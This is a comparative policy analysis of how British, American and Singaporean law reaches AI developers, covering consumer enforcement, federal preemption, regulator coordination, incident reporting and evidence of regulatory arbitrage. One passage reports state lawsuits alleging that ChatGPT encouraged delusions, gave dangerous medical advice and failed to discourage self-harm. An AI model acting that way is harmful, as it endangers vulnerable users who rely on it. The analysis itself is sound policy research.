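Singapore's IMDA regulates communications and media, as Ofcom does in Britain, but it also serves as the country's Personal Data Protection Commission, a role Britain gives to a separate regulator. As the Commission, it can fine a company that misuses personal data up to S$1 million, or 10 percent of its turnover in Singapore if that is higher. But IMDA's frameworks for AI models are voluntary, so it has no comparable power over a developer whose model is inaccurate or unsafe.

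The Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, which IMDA and its AI Verify Foundation completed in May 2024, suggests dividing responsibility by how much control each company has over a system, as cloud companies and their customers already do for security. The framework also recommends that developers disclose basic facts about their models in a standard form, which it compares to food labelling. In January 2026 IMDA added a framework for AI agents, which advises companies to limit the tools and data an agent can use and to require human approval at important points.

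IMDA also offers a way to check whether companies follow such advice. AI Verify, launched in 2022, is a testing framework with software tools that companies run themselves. Project Moonshot, added in 2024, tests language models. In a 2025 pilot, the AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testers. The pilot tested finished applications rather than the underlying models, which fits Wang and colleagues' argument that regulators should focus on uses. Such a test could well find the missing "not" in a hospital's letters, but the hospital decides whether to run it, and the developer does not have to act on the result.

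### Consumer law and the suits against OpenAI

A developer that falls outside every sectoral regulator's remit must still obey general law. American authorities have used such law against AI companies more than once, mostly consumer law.

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in most kinds of business. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Neither test depends on whether a chatbot was giving financial, medical or legal help.

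The FTC's case against DoNotPay shows how the agency can fill a gap left by sectoral regulators. The company advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", but the bodies that license lawyers did not supervise it. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order that became final in 2025, the company had to pay $193,000 and stop claiming without evidence that the chatbot performed like a human lawyer.

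The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the Act's general ban, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision removed its main route to refunds for consumers. It also has no authority over banks. Even where the FTC has authority, its leaders can choose not to use it. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate detailed fake product reviews, and prohibited the company from selling that function. A new majority cancelled the order in December 2025, concluding that the original complaint was legally inadequate and that the order burdened innovation. This made developers less likely to be held responsible for what their users might do, even though the statute had not changed.

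State attorneys general can also take enforcement action, because most states have similar consumer laws. Many of these laws allow fines for a first violation. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a generative AI tool that summarised patients' records. The state alleged that the company had overstated the tool's accuracy. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to tell customers about the tool's limits. The case is similar to that of the missing "not". Consumer law let the state deal with the developer without first going through a hospital or deciding whether the tool was a medical device.

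The suits against OpenAI are much larger. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

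These are allegations, and courts may take years to decide them. But the complaints already treat bad medical advice and encouragement of self-harm as results of the same product and the same claims about its safety, so one court can consider them together, which a sectoral regulator cannot do.

British consumer law gives the CMA stronger remedies than the FTC has. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide for itself whether a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. It could in principle act against a developer that exaggerated its chatbot's reliability. Harm that reaches people through a deployer is harder to address. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, objects that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources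 and are worse placed to find the fault.

In Singapore, the Competition and Consumer Commission can investigate unfair practices under the Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act, but it cannot impose fines and has to ask a court for an order to stop them. A consumer can also bring a claim worth up to S$20,000 to the Small Claims Tribunals, or S$30,000 if both sides agree. Such a claim is cheap and quick for one person complaining about one bad answer, but it gives a developer little reason to change a model.

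In all three countries, consumer law works best against a company that has made a false promise. A developer that warns users about errors and promises little is harder to accuse of deception, even if its chatbot causes the same harm.

### The fight over state laws

State attorneys general and state AI laws cover much of what federal law does not. The White House wants Congress to restrict part of this state oversight, which Congress can do by passing a federal law that overrides state law (preemption).

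In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump then tried to weaken state laws without Congress. In December 2025, he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court and the FTC to explain when federal consumer law overrides them. Neither step could repeal a state law, so Trump went back to Congress with the March 2026 framework.

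The White House wants to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It would bar states from regulating AI development at all, because it considers development an interstate matter with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States could still enforce general laws against developers, including those that prevent fraud and protect children and consumers. Most of the claims against OpenAI would therefore seem to survive.

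But the framework opposes letting states penalise developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". That could matter where a state alleges that a chatbot helped a user commit violence. OpenAI might argue that the state was punishing it for the user's crime, and the state might answer that it was enforcing the law against OpenAI's own misleading safety claims. The framework does not indicate which argument should win.

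A rival proposal in Congress would override fewer state laws and impose stricter requirements on developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. It would override state laws that specifically regulate model development for three years, but not state laws on how people use or deploy models. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

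A document from Trahan's office lists the state laws that the bill would override. California could no longer require developers to publish summaries of their training data, and it would lose part of its law on marking AI-generated content. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", although Roll Call notes that the bill itself does not distinguish this from preemption.

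Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the draft would make federal standards a maximum for state laws instead of a minimum. He argues that states have often acted while Congress stalled, and that under the draft they could not respond to new dangers while waiting for Congress. Obernolte defends the draft, arguing that one clear federal framework would protect Americans and still encourage innovation.

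Obernolte has a good argument on catastrophic risk. The same model serves every state, and the draft would replace the state duties with similar federal ones that the states could still enforce. Carson's objection is stronger where the draft removes a state duty without an equivalent replacement. It is much stronger against the White House framework, which would also restrict state laws on the use of AI.

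Other bills would change the powers of federal agencies. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules, including sectoral rules, that impede an AI product. In the same month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing before deploying them. This would give the government compulsory access to models, which neither the United States nor Britain now has.

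All these proposals will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, after the November 2026 elections, while the state laws would remain in force.

### Who coordinates the regulators

British regulators coordinate mainly through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), whose members are the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and Ofcom. The members compare how their rules apply to AI and try to resolve conflicts between those rules. In October 2025, for example, they asked businesses about the legal uncertainty of using AI agents. For a year from April 2024, they also ran a service that gave companies a joint answer to questions involving several regulators.

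The DRCF has no legal powers of its own, and each member can use only the powers it already has. If a chatbot's pension advice falls outside the FCA's perimeter, coordinating with Ofcom does not give the FCA power over it. The MHRA is not a member, so if a user asked a chatbot about a pension, chest pain and an election, the pension and election questions would concern forum members, but the chest pain question would concern a regulator outside the forum.

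Mills devoted the second of his seven recommendations for the FCA to this subject. He argued that coordination is "an imperative for UK sectoral regulators" because Britain has neither a dedicated AI regulator nor an AI statute that crosses sectors. He divided the work into three areas, each with its own group of authorities:

- For risks centred on financial services, the FCA would work mainly with the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the bodies that handle complaints and compensation.
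- For fraud, financial crime and cyber attacks, it would share warnings earlier with government agencies and companies, and build a relationship with the AI Security Institute so that it hears about new model capabilities.
- For consumer protection, data and competition, it would work through the DRCF, which would consider how to involve regulators outside its membership.

Mills also suggested that the FCA and other authorities write a plan for AI incidents that affect many firms at once. The plan would set out when to escalate a problem, who does what, and how they communicate, and the authorities would rehearse it in exercises. They could do most of this without new legislation, so the recommendation would be easy to adopt, but its effect would be limited because no participant would gain any power over a developer.

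The UK government added higher-level coordination in late November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Such a committee can settle disagreements between ministers and decide which laws to propose, but it does not normally direct an independent regulator's decisions about a particular company.

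The US president has more direct control over federal regulators. Agencies must send significant draft rules to a White House office for review, and an executive order of February 2025 extended this requirement to most independent agencies, including the FTC and the FCC. The White House can therefore block or delay a rule that conflicts with its policy. It is the strongest coordinator in the three countries, but it can stop new rules more easily than it can fill gaps between existing ones. It cannot use the review process to give an agency power that Congress withheld, and it has no authority over state regulators.

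Singapore needs less coordination within finance because it has one financial regulator. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the central bank and also supervises banks, insurers, securities firms and financial advisers. This work is split among three authorities in the United Kingdom, and among several federal agencies and every state's insurance regulator in the United States.

MAS can therefore write one set of expectations for the whole industry. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk management and took comments until January 31, 2026. Under the proposal, every financial institution would keep a list of its AI uses and rate each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Controls on testing, human oversight, suppliers and changes to a system would depend on the rating. The proposal covers generative AI and agents, and would give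 firms 12 months to prepare. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) supervises both banks and insurers, so it could notice the pattern if a bank and an insurer there both used the model that drops the word "not". Having a single financial regulator also gives firms less room to choose a lenient supervisor, as Countrywide did in the US. But MAS, like the FCA, supervises neither the hospital nor the developer.

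To coordinate across sectors, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced a National AI Council in February 2026, which he chairs. The council mainly directs national AI projects in manufacturing, connectivity, finance and health care. This gives one group of ministers an overview of several sectors, and a small government with few regulators can act on their decisions quickly. However, the council is not a regulator, and its main purpose is to spread the use of AI.

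MAS and the FCA have also had a partnership since November 2025 to test AI products jointly and share what they learn, which should help firms that operate in both countries. Cooperating in this way is easier for either regulator than supervising a chatbot developer in its own country.

### How quickly a perimeter can move

The UK Treasury can change the list of regulated financial activities by an order that Parliament approves, without a new act. This can still be slow. In February 2021, a review for the FCA's board recommended that the government urgently bring buy-now-pay-later credit under FCA regulation, but the new rules were not due to begin until July 2026.

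Parliament moved much faster over the Grok images, and within about 12 weeks it had created a power to extend the Online Safety Act. It seems to have moved faster because the scandal was visible and the subject was narrow. The attempt to write a general AI law shows how slow the process can be without those conditions.

In July 2024, the UK government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but no bill followed (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that the government had described the planned bill's subject as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with existing systems such as ChatGPT.

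The UK government had earlier promised to find out whether the regulators needed more power. In 2024 a House of Commons committee welcomed its plan to analyse the gaps, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. The regulators had told the committee that they were well placed to handle AI in their own sectors. The committee recommended that ministers report to Parliament every quarter on whether the approach was working, and warned that the coming election would delay any new law.

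Pressure from Parliament grew on September 14, 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single independent regulator. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's summary of its report, explains that existing law applies mainly when someone deploys a system. Regulators cannot test systems before release or block dangerous ones.

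The committee's bill would sort AI systems by risk and require every company in the supply chain, including the developer, to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to human rights. High-risk systems would need approval in advance. The bill would ban some uses, as well as extremely powerful systems that might escape human control. Rijo counts 20 recommendations, and ministers had two months to reply to them.

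The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee followed on November 18 with a list of ten gaps. The gaps include the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of any legal power to obtain access to models or halt a deployment in Britain. The committee wants specific rules, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international agreement.

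In October, ministers were still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). By December the government had decided on the order of its next steps, but not on the content of the rules. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement on safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law, and would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to do so.

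Burnham explained his reasons to senior members of Parliament on November 30. The AI Security Institute had written to him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He proposed four principles for a global agreement: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Independent experts might work inside the laboratories. He added that people in the industry had told him governments needed to intervene.

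The argument for starting abroad is sound because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges, companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and British law has limited reach over them. But the plan depends on those same countries. In September Trump told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to restrain advanced AI, hours before Burnham called there for a single set of global standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Waiting for an agreement would also leave open gaps that Britain could close alone, such as the FCA's uncertain authority over chatbots that recommend pensions to people in Britain.

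In the United States, only Congress can give a federal agency a new field to regulate. An agency can reinterpret its existing statutes, but since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Developers therefore have a better chance of overturning an expansion in court. Relaxing the rules is easier, and the FDA's changes of January 2026 took effect immediately. Because expanding regulation takes years of legislation or litigation, the regulatory perimeter will tend to shrink.

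Singapore's parliament can act quickly because one party has held a large majority since independence. In 2024 the government wanted to prohibit realistic fake images and recordings of election candidates before the next general election. It introduced a bill on September 9, and Parliament passed it 36 days later, on October 15.

Some changes take longer. For years, a company could run a cryptocurrency business from Singapore without a licence if all its customers were abroad. This let firms benefit from Singapore's reputation without being supervised there. Parliament passed a law to close the gap in April 2022, but MAS did not bring the licensing rules into force until June 30, 2025, more than three years later. It gave existing firms no transition period, so they had to get a licence or stop serving foreign customers by that date.

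Singapore's parliament can pass laws quickly, which also makes loopholes less valuable to developers because the government might close them within weeks. This deters developers only if the government is willing to act, and so far it has preferred voluntary rules for the companies that build models.

### Reports of harm that crosses sectors

None of the three countries has an authority that collects reports of ordinary AI failures from every sector and compares them by model.

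Britain comes closest to a single reporting channel for cyber attacks. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The bill would not help with a model's own errors, such as dropping the word "not", because they are not attacks. The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposes a body that would be the central point of contact for concerns about AI.

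American reporting is stronger for individual consumer complaints and critical safety incidents than for harms in between. Thousands of federal, state and local investigators can search the FTC's Consumer Sentinel database, which collects consumer complaints from every sector. It is useful for finding fraud, but a person who complains about a wrongly rejected refund will probably not know that a model caused the rejection. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, while New York will allow 72 hours.

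Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and colleagues' 2026 comparison of reporting rules in California and the EU. Neither regime has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report, and neither requires reports of near misses. A shared fault in a general-purpose model is likely to appear first as many small incidents.

In Singapore, a bank must tell MAS within an hour of discovering a serious system failure or security breach, and explain the cause within 14 days. These deadlines apply to severe disruption and probably not to wrong answers from an AI system. IMDA's generative AI framework recommends that developers set up ways to report and fix incidents, but doesn't require them to report any.

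### The answers compared

| Question | United Kingdom | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reach a developer directly? | The ICO on personal data, the CMA on competition and consumer law | The FTC and state attorneys general, and some states on catastrophic risk | IMDA on personal data, and the consumer commission through the courts |
| What backstop law applies? | Consumer law, with fines of up to 10 percent of turnover | Federal and state consumer law, with fines in many states | Consumer law, with court orders and small claims |
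| Who coordinates, and with what power? | The DRCF, with no powers of its own, and a new Cabinet committee | The White House, which can hold up federal rules but not state ones | A council under the prime minister, and MAS within finance |
| Who can move a perimeter, and how quickly? | The Treasury or Parliament, in 12 weeks for one power and over five years for buy-now-pay-later | Congress, usually slowly, though agencies can relax policies at once | Parliament, in 36 days for one law, though another took three years to apply |
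| Who receives reports of ordinary harm across sectors? | Nobody | The FTC, from consumers, but not by model | Nobody |

The first two rows show that developers are subject to the law in each of these countries, but most of the powers concern personal data, competition or misleading claims. No authority in the table can order a developer to correct a model simply because it gives unreliable answers in several sectors.

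Of the three countries, the United States has done the most to enforce general law against developers, even though its federal government is the most opposed to new AI rules. Much of that enforcement comes from the states. The outcome of the fight over federal preemption of state law will therefore affect the size of the US regulatory gap more than the White House's refusal to create a new agency, which mostly keeps things as they are.

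Singapore has the fewest boundaries between regulators of the three countries, and its government can redraw them quickly. Both help prevent arbitrage between financial licences, but they make less difference to a developer that needs no licence. Britain's AI Security Institute has the technical expertise to find faults in models but not the legal power to act on them.

The last row may be the easiest to change, since a government can collect and compare reports without deciding how to regulate models. It also affects the other rows, because if regulators cannot see a shared fault, they have no reason to call on the developer and ministers have no evidence for moving a regulatory perimeter.

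## Whether developers exploit the gaps

Gaps in oversight remain in Britain, the United States and Singapore, and developers benefit from them. But a developer can fall outside a sector's rules without having arranged anything, so the benefit alone does not show regulatory arbitrage. A product amounts to arbitrage if it meets four conditions:

- same job: it does substantially what a regulated product does
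- lighter treatment: the law, or a regulator's reading of it, places fewer duties on it
- motive: the developer chose its design or label for that reason
- movement: business moves to it as a result

Bank conduits met all four conditions, because they left the risk with the bank but required far less capital, and banks moved loans into them for that reason. Without the motive, the other three conditions describe Goodhart's boundary problem, in which business drifts to firms just outside the rules.

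AI products meet the conditions unevenly. In the table, "inferred" means that the known facts fit but also have another plausible explanation.

| Condition | Financial guidance | Health answers | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same job | Shown for some answers | Shown for some answers, such as advice on urgency | Shown for some content, such as sexual images |
| Lighter treatment | Shown in practice, disputed in law | Shown in practice, unsettled in law | Shown |
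| Motive | No direct evidence | Inferred from labels and choice of products | No direct evidence |
| Movement | Inferred from surveys and rivals' complaints | No evidence | No evidence |

Lighter regulatory treatment is the best-documented condition for arbitrage. In American health care, few other rules apply to a chatbot if the FDA does not treat it as a device. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* counts more than 200 state AI statutes in 48 states, but describes them as narrow and mostly about transparency, consumer protection and child safety.

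A shift from regulated services to general-purpose AI is much harder to establish, because high usage does not show what people would have done otherwise. In Britain, about 4 million more adults ask general-purpose AI financial questions than receive regulated advice, so at least that many had no adviser to leave. Many of them may otherwise have searched the web or asked a relative, neither of which needs a licence.

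The health figures are also weak evidence that business has moved from regulated products. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that health care accounts for more than 5 percent of ChatGPT messages and that over 40 million people ask about it every day. A fall in the use of certified symptom checkers, such as Ada in Europe, would be better evidence.

### Evidence of motive

Developers did not build general chatbots to avoid financial or medical rules. They train the underlying models without any particular use in mind, as Wang and colleagues explain. Users then asked the chatbots, which could discuss almost anything, about their pensions and symptoms.

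This explains the original products, but not what developers did once they knew what people were asking. Since then, they have rewritten terms of use, launched health and finance products, and lobbied over the rules.

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI updated its *Usage Policies* to prohibit the use of its services for "tailored advice that requires a license," such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, wrote that the clause was "not a new change to our terms" and that ChatGPT behaved as before, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI debunks 'ban' on ChatGPT health and legal advice*.

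The clause is weak evidence of arbitrage, even though it put a new label on an unchanged product. Singhal was right that the idea was old, since OpenAI's earlier policy for companies building on its models had already barred tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. The clause also does little to change how a sectoral regulator would classify ChatGPT, because a disclaimer alone does not determine the classification.

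Lawyers mostly read the clause as protection against lawsuits. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Donelson, concludes that the changes "essentially attempt to limit liability", while users can still ask for legal, medical and financial advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes a similar view that OpenAI wanted to "overtly shift" responsibility to users, and adds that the company did not respond to a question about its intent.

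OpenAI has since relied on its terms of use in court. In November 2025 it answered a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Among other defences, it argued that he had broken terms that prohibit using the service for self-harm and require parental consent for users under 18. Terms of use can therefore serve a legal purpose unrelated to how people use the product, though OpenAI used them here to limit its liability rather than to avoid a sectoral regulator.

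OpenAI's marketing is harder to reconcile with its disclaimers. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it promoted the model as its best yet for health questions, while adding that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional. Five months later it launched ChatGPT Health with a disclaimer that closely follows the American legal definition of a medical device. The wording shows that OpenAI knew the definition, but not that it designed the feature to fall outside it, because any careful company would have lawyers check such a statement.

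OpenAI's choice of health products is more suggestive. STAT's *OpenAI wants to ‘have their cake and eat it too’* says the company's health work has been "largely limited to nonregulated areas", even though it launched separate products for consumers, hospitals and clinicians within about four months. A company that wanted to avoid device rules would choose products this way, but so would one that wanted to start with less dangerous uses, which regulators would generally prefer.

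OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health a day after the FDA relaxed its guidance, but the timing is weaker evidence that OpenAI exploited a regulatory gap than it looks. Aguilar (2026), in *OpenAI invites you to upload medical records to ChatGPT*, describes the change as the FDA delivering on a promise to remove barriers for health technology. OpenAI could not have built the feature in response to guidance published the day before, though it might have expected the change. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced a health product on January 11, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*. Competition between the two companies could explain both dates.

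Anthropic's approach to finance shows how a developer can enter a regulated field without regulatory arbitrage. In mid-September 2026 it launched Claude for Financial Advisors, with the broker Charles Schwab among its early partners. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, reports that investment recommendations and other regulated activities remain subject to human review and approval. Anthropic recommends a version that keeps audit logs, and one of its tools checks text for clients against the SEC's marketing rule. Anthropic avoids acting as an adviser, but a licensed adviser still owes the client every legal duty, so the activity is not regulated more lightly.

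Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October 2026 provides some evidence about developers' incentives. According to Almazora, the company told investors that the law had not settled whether AI systems are products or services, and that the answer could affect its liability. Product makers can be liable for a defect even if they were not careless, so a developer has a reason to call its system a service. But that label could cause problems under financial law, which regulates the service of giving advice. A developer that chose labels only to avoid rules would therefore struggle to find one that worked in every sector. Securities filings are also weak evidence of motive, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from shareholders' claims.

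In communications, X's restriction on Grok's image generation is better explained as a hurried response to public anger than as an attempt to move a function to where the law was lighter. On January 9, 2026, X began telling people who asked Grok's account for images that only paying subscribers could have them. Anyone could still make such requests in the standalone Grok app, which would fit arbitrage because Ofcom had less power over the app. But free users could also still edit images through another button on X itself, where the Online Safety Act applied in full.

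### Lobbying over definitions

Companies can also try to change a regulatory boundary instead of moving a product across it. In April 2026, OpenAI published proposals for American health policy. OpenAI's *Keeping Patients First* states that the proposals "work within our existing system", in which the FDA regulates devices and states license doctors. According to *OpenAI releases healthcare AI policy blueprint* (2026), the company wants updated regulatory pathways for AI-supported care and wider rights for patients to gather their own medical data. It also asks the FDA to clarify which low-risk uses of AI need no review.

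Experts told STAT that the proposals were somewhat reasonable but would disproportionately help OpenAI. A clearer line would help every developer plan, and OpenAI would gain most if the FDA drew it leniently. More patient data would also make ChatGPT Health more useful.

OpenAI had made a similar argument to EU officials in a 2022 paper, which *Time* magazine published the following year. The company said GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The final AI Act put general-purpose models in a separate category. The position suited OpenAI commercially, but Wang and colleagues reached much the same view on academic grounds, so self-interest alone does not show that OpenAI was insincere.

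For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture, in which industry influence leads to policy that harms the public interest. Fifteen identified agenda-setting as a channel of influence, and 13 identified direct advocacy. The interviews record expert opinion and do not measure how much any rule changed.

Lobbying shows that developers have money at stake in where a regulatory boundary falls, which makes arbitrage more plausible. It does not meet the motive condition, because a company can campaign for a narrow definition of a medical device without having designed its chatbot to fit one. The public record still lacks a product decision that made commercial sense only because of a sector's rules, as bank conduits did only because capital charges were unequal.

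### How well the banking analogy holds

Conduits were easy to recognise as arbitrage partly because a loan was the same on a regulated or an unregulated balance sheet, which made the two arrangements close substitutes. A chatbot's pension recommendation may use the same words as an adviser's, but the customer gives up the protections of regulated advice, so arbitrage in the strict sense is less likely. Chatbots will become closer substitutes for advisers if they also start to carry out transactions. Mills expects the risk of arbitrage to rise as AI acts more independently.

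A bank could also calculate its saving in cents per $100 of loans, but no such figure exists for a chatbot. The FDA's fees are trivial for a large developer. In the year to September 2026, it charged $26,067 to review a device that resembled one already on the market and $173,782 for a new type of moderate-risk device. Producing the evidence is a greater burden. According to the Cato Institute, the maker of a new type of device typically needs clinical data, laboratory test results and a detailed case that the controls make it reasonably safe. A developer that updates its model every few months might have to repeat some of that work. The saving and the incentive could therefore be large, but outsiders cannot compare the saving with the developer's profit the way Acharya and colleagues did for banks.

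A developer can move a product outside a regulator's perimeter more easily than a bank could move assets. A bank needed a new legal entity, a credit rating and investors for its conduit, while a developer can change a product description or switch off a feature in a day. A general chatbot is usually outside the perimeter already. Arbitrage is therefore more likely where a developer has a reason to try it, but many products will also be outside a perimeter without any attempt to avoid regulation.

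Public guarantees encouraged banks to take risks, but no government insures chatbot users against bad advice or promises to rescue a developer's customers. This removes one cause of arbitrage, because a developer cannot profit by passing losses to a public insurance fund, though it may still profit by leaving them with users. Investors in conduits insisted on a guarantee from the sponsoring bank, whereas many chatbot users don't realise they have no formal protection.

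The data are also much worse. The banking researchers could follow individual conduits and loans, but developers hold the equivalent records of AI use, so outsiders rely on surveys and the totals that companies choose to publish. Poor data make arbitrage more likely, because developers are less likely to be caught, and make the current lack of evidence of it less reassuring.

### The repeated game between governments and firms

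A single comparison of costs and savings leaves out how a government might respond. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes a three-step game that can repeat.

A government first decides whether to regulate a technology within its borders. If it does, each company decides whether to comply, withdraw from the market or evade the rules. Evasion in this model means moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still serving customers in the original one. The government then either tolerates the evasion or closes the loophole, often by extending its law to conduct abroad. Companies respond again, until the process settles on one of four outcomes: no regulation, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or withdrawal.

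Evasion is easiest for digital services because companies can supply them from anywhere. Google scanned the books for its Google Books service in the United States, where copyright law has a broad fair-use defence, and Europeans could still search the results. But governments can respond forcefully. After an American court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress passed a law in 2018 that required American companies to produce such data wherever they kept it. Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion "relatively rare", partly because companies expect responses like this.

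When governments compete with each other, a company can share its gains with a country that offers light rules, for example through jobs and exports, and so encourage that country to keep them light. Ireland's treatment of technology companies is their main example. They also argue that American technology companies used fears of losing the innovation race to press California's governor to veto an AI safety bill in 2024. Four arrangements can follow: separate national rules that coexist, international harmonisation, one large market's rules becoming the standard everywhere, or fragmentation. For AI, they predict fragmentation with occasional cooperation, because governments consider the technology too important to accept another country's rules.

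The model concerns countries, so it does not directly explain how a developer chooses between sectors. OpenAI's initial decision not to offer ChatGPT Health in Britain and most of Europe would count as withdrawal rather than evasion, if regulation was the reason. But the model's third step helps explain sectoral oversight, because a sectoral regulator usually has to ask ministers or a legislature to close a loophole.

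How long the government takes to close a gap affects whether arbitrage is profitable. The firm in the earlier invented example would spend £1.5 million redesigning its money-guidance app and save £1 million a year by relaunching it as a general assistant. Ignoring penalties and lost customers, if the government closed the gap after 12 weeks, the firm would have saved about £230,000 and lost money on the redesign. If the gap lasted five years, as it did for buy-now-pay-later credit, the firm would have saved £5 million. Slow responses therefore weaken the deterrent that Lancieri and colleagues use to explain why evasion is rare.

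*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) studies a game that is closer to the sector problem. A general-purpose developer and a specialist firm build a product together and bargain in advance over how to share the revenue. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them, the developer chooses how safe and capable to make its model, and the specialist then adapts the model for a particular use.

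In this game, a weak standard that binds only the specialist can make the final product less safe than no standard would, because the developer can put less effort into safety knowing that the specialist will have to make up the difference. Stronger rules in the right place can leave both companies better off. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody has shown that developers behave this way. If they did, they would be leaving safety work to licensed firms such as the bank or hospital without relabeling anything or moving customers, a form of exploitation that the four conditions don't cover.

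### A study that could settle the question

Researchers would learn most by following products and their users while a regulatory perimeter changes. Finance would suit such a study because researchers can lawfully ask a chatbot about pensions as often as they like. The perimeter would change, for example, if the FCA revised its guidance so that a developer whose chatbot often recommends named investments to individuals counted as being in the business of giving advice.

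Researchers would start collecting data before the FCA announced any rule change. Each week they would put the same 500 pension and investment questions to the main chatbots, from accounts in Britain and in a country whose rules were not changing, such as Canada. Graders who did not know an answer's date or country would classify it as an explanation, a recommendation of a named plan, or a refusal. The researchers would also keep copies of each chatbot's terms and advertising, and a record of its features.

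To measure movement, they would recruit a panel of consumers willing to share their financial chats and say whether they had also used an adviser. Licensed firms could report how many customers they gain and lose. Mills has already suggested that the FCA monitor how far consumers rely on AI and how developers' business models change, and that monitoring would provide part of the baseline.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that named recommendations fell from 40 to 15 percent of answers in Britain and from 40 to 35 percent in Canada. The 5-point fall in Canada would reflect changes that developers made everywhere, so the new guidance would account for the other 20 points of the British fall.

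That result alone would not distinguish arbitrage from honest compliance, so the researchers would also show the new British "explanations" to a second group and ask which plan, if any, the chatbot favoured. If most could identify the favoured plan, the developer would have changed only the form of the advice.

| What researchers would measure | Arbitrage | Compliance | Customers drifting on their own |
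|---|---|---|---|
| Products and labels | Change so as to stay just outside the new line | Change to meet the new rules | No change linked to the rule |
| Answers to the standard questions | Favour the same plans without naming them | Stop favouring a plan, or come with the required checks | Continue as before |
| Use of chatbots and advisers | Customers stay with the relabelled product | Some customers may move to licensed firms | Follows price and quality, not the date of the rule |

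The comparison with Canada would underestimate the effect of the British rule if a developer changed its product worldwide to avoid maintaining two versions. Apple did something similar when it adopted the EU's required charging port for iPhones everywhere. Developers might also act as soon as they expected a change, so the researchers would need records from well before the announcement.

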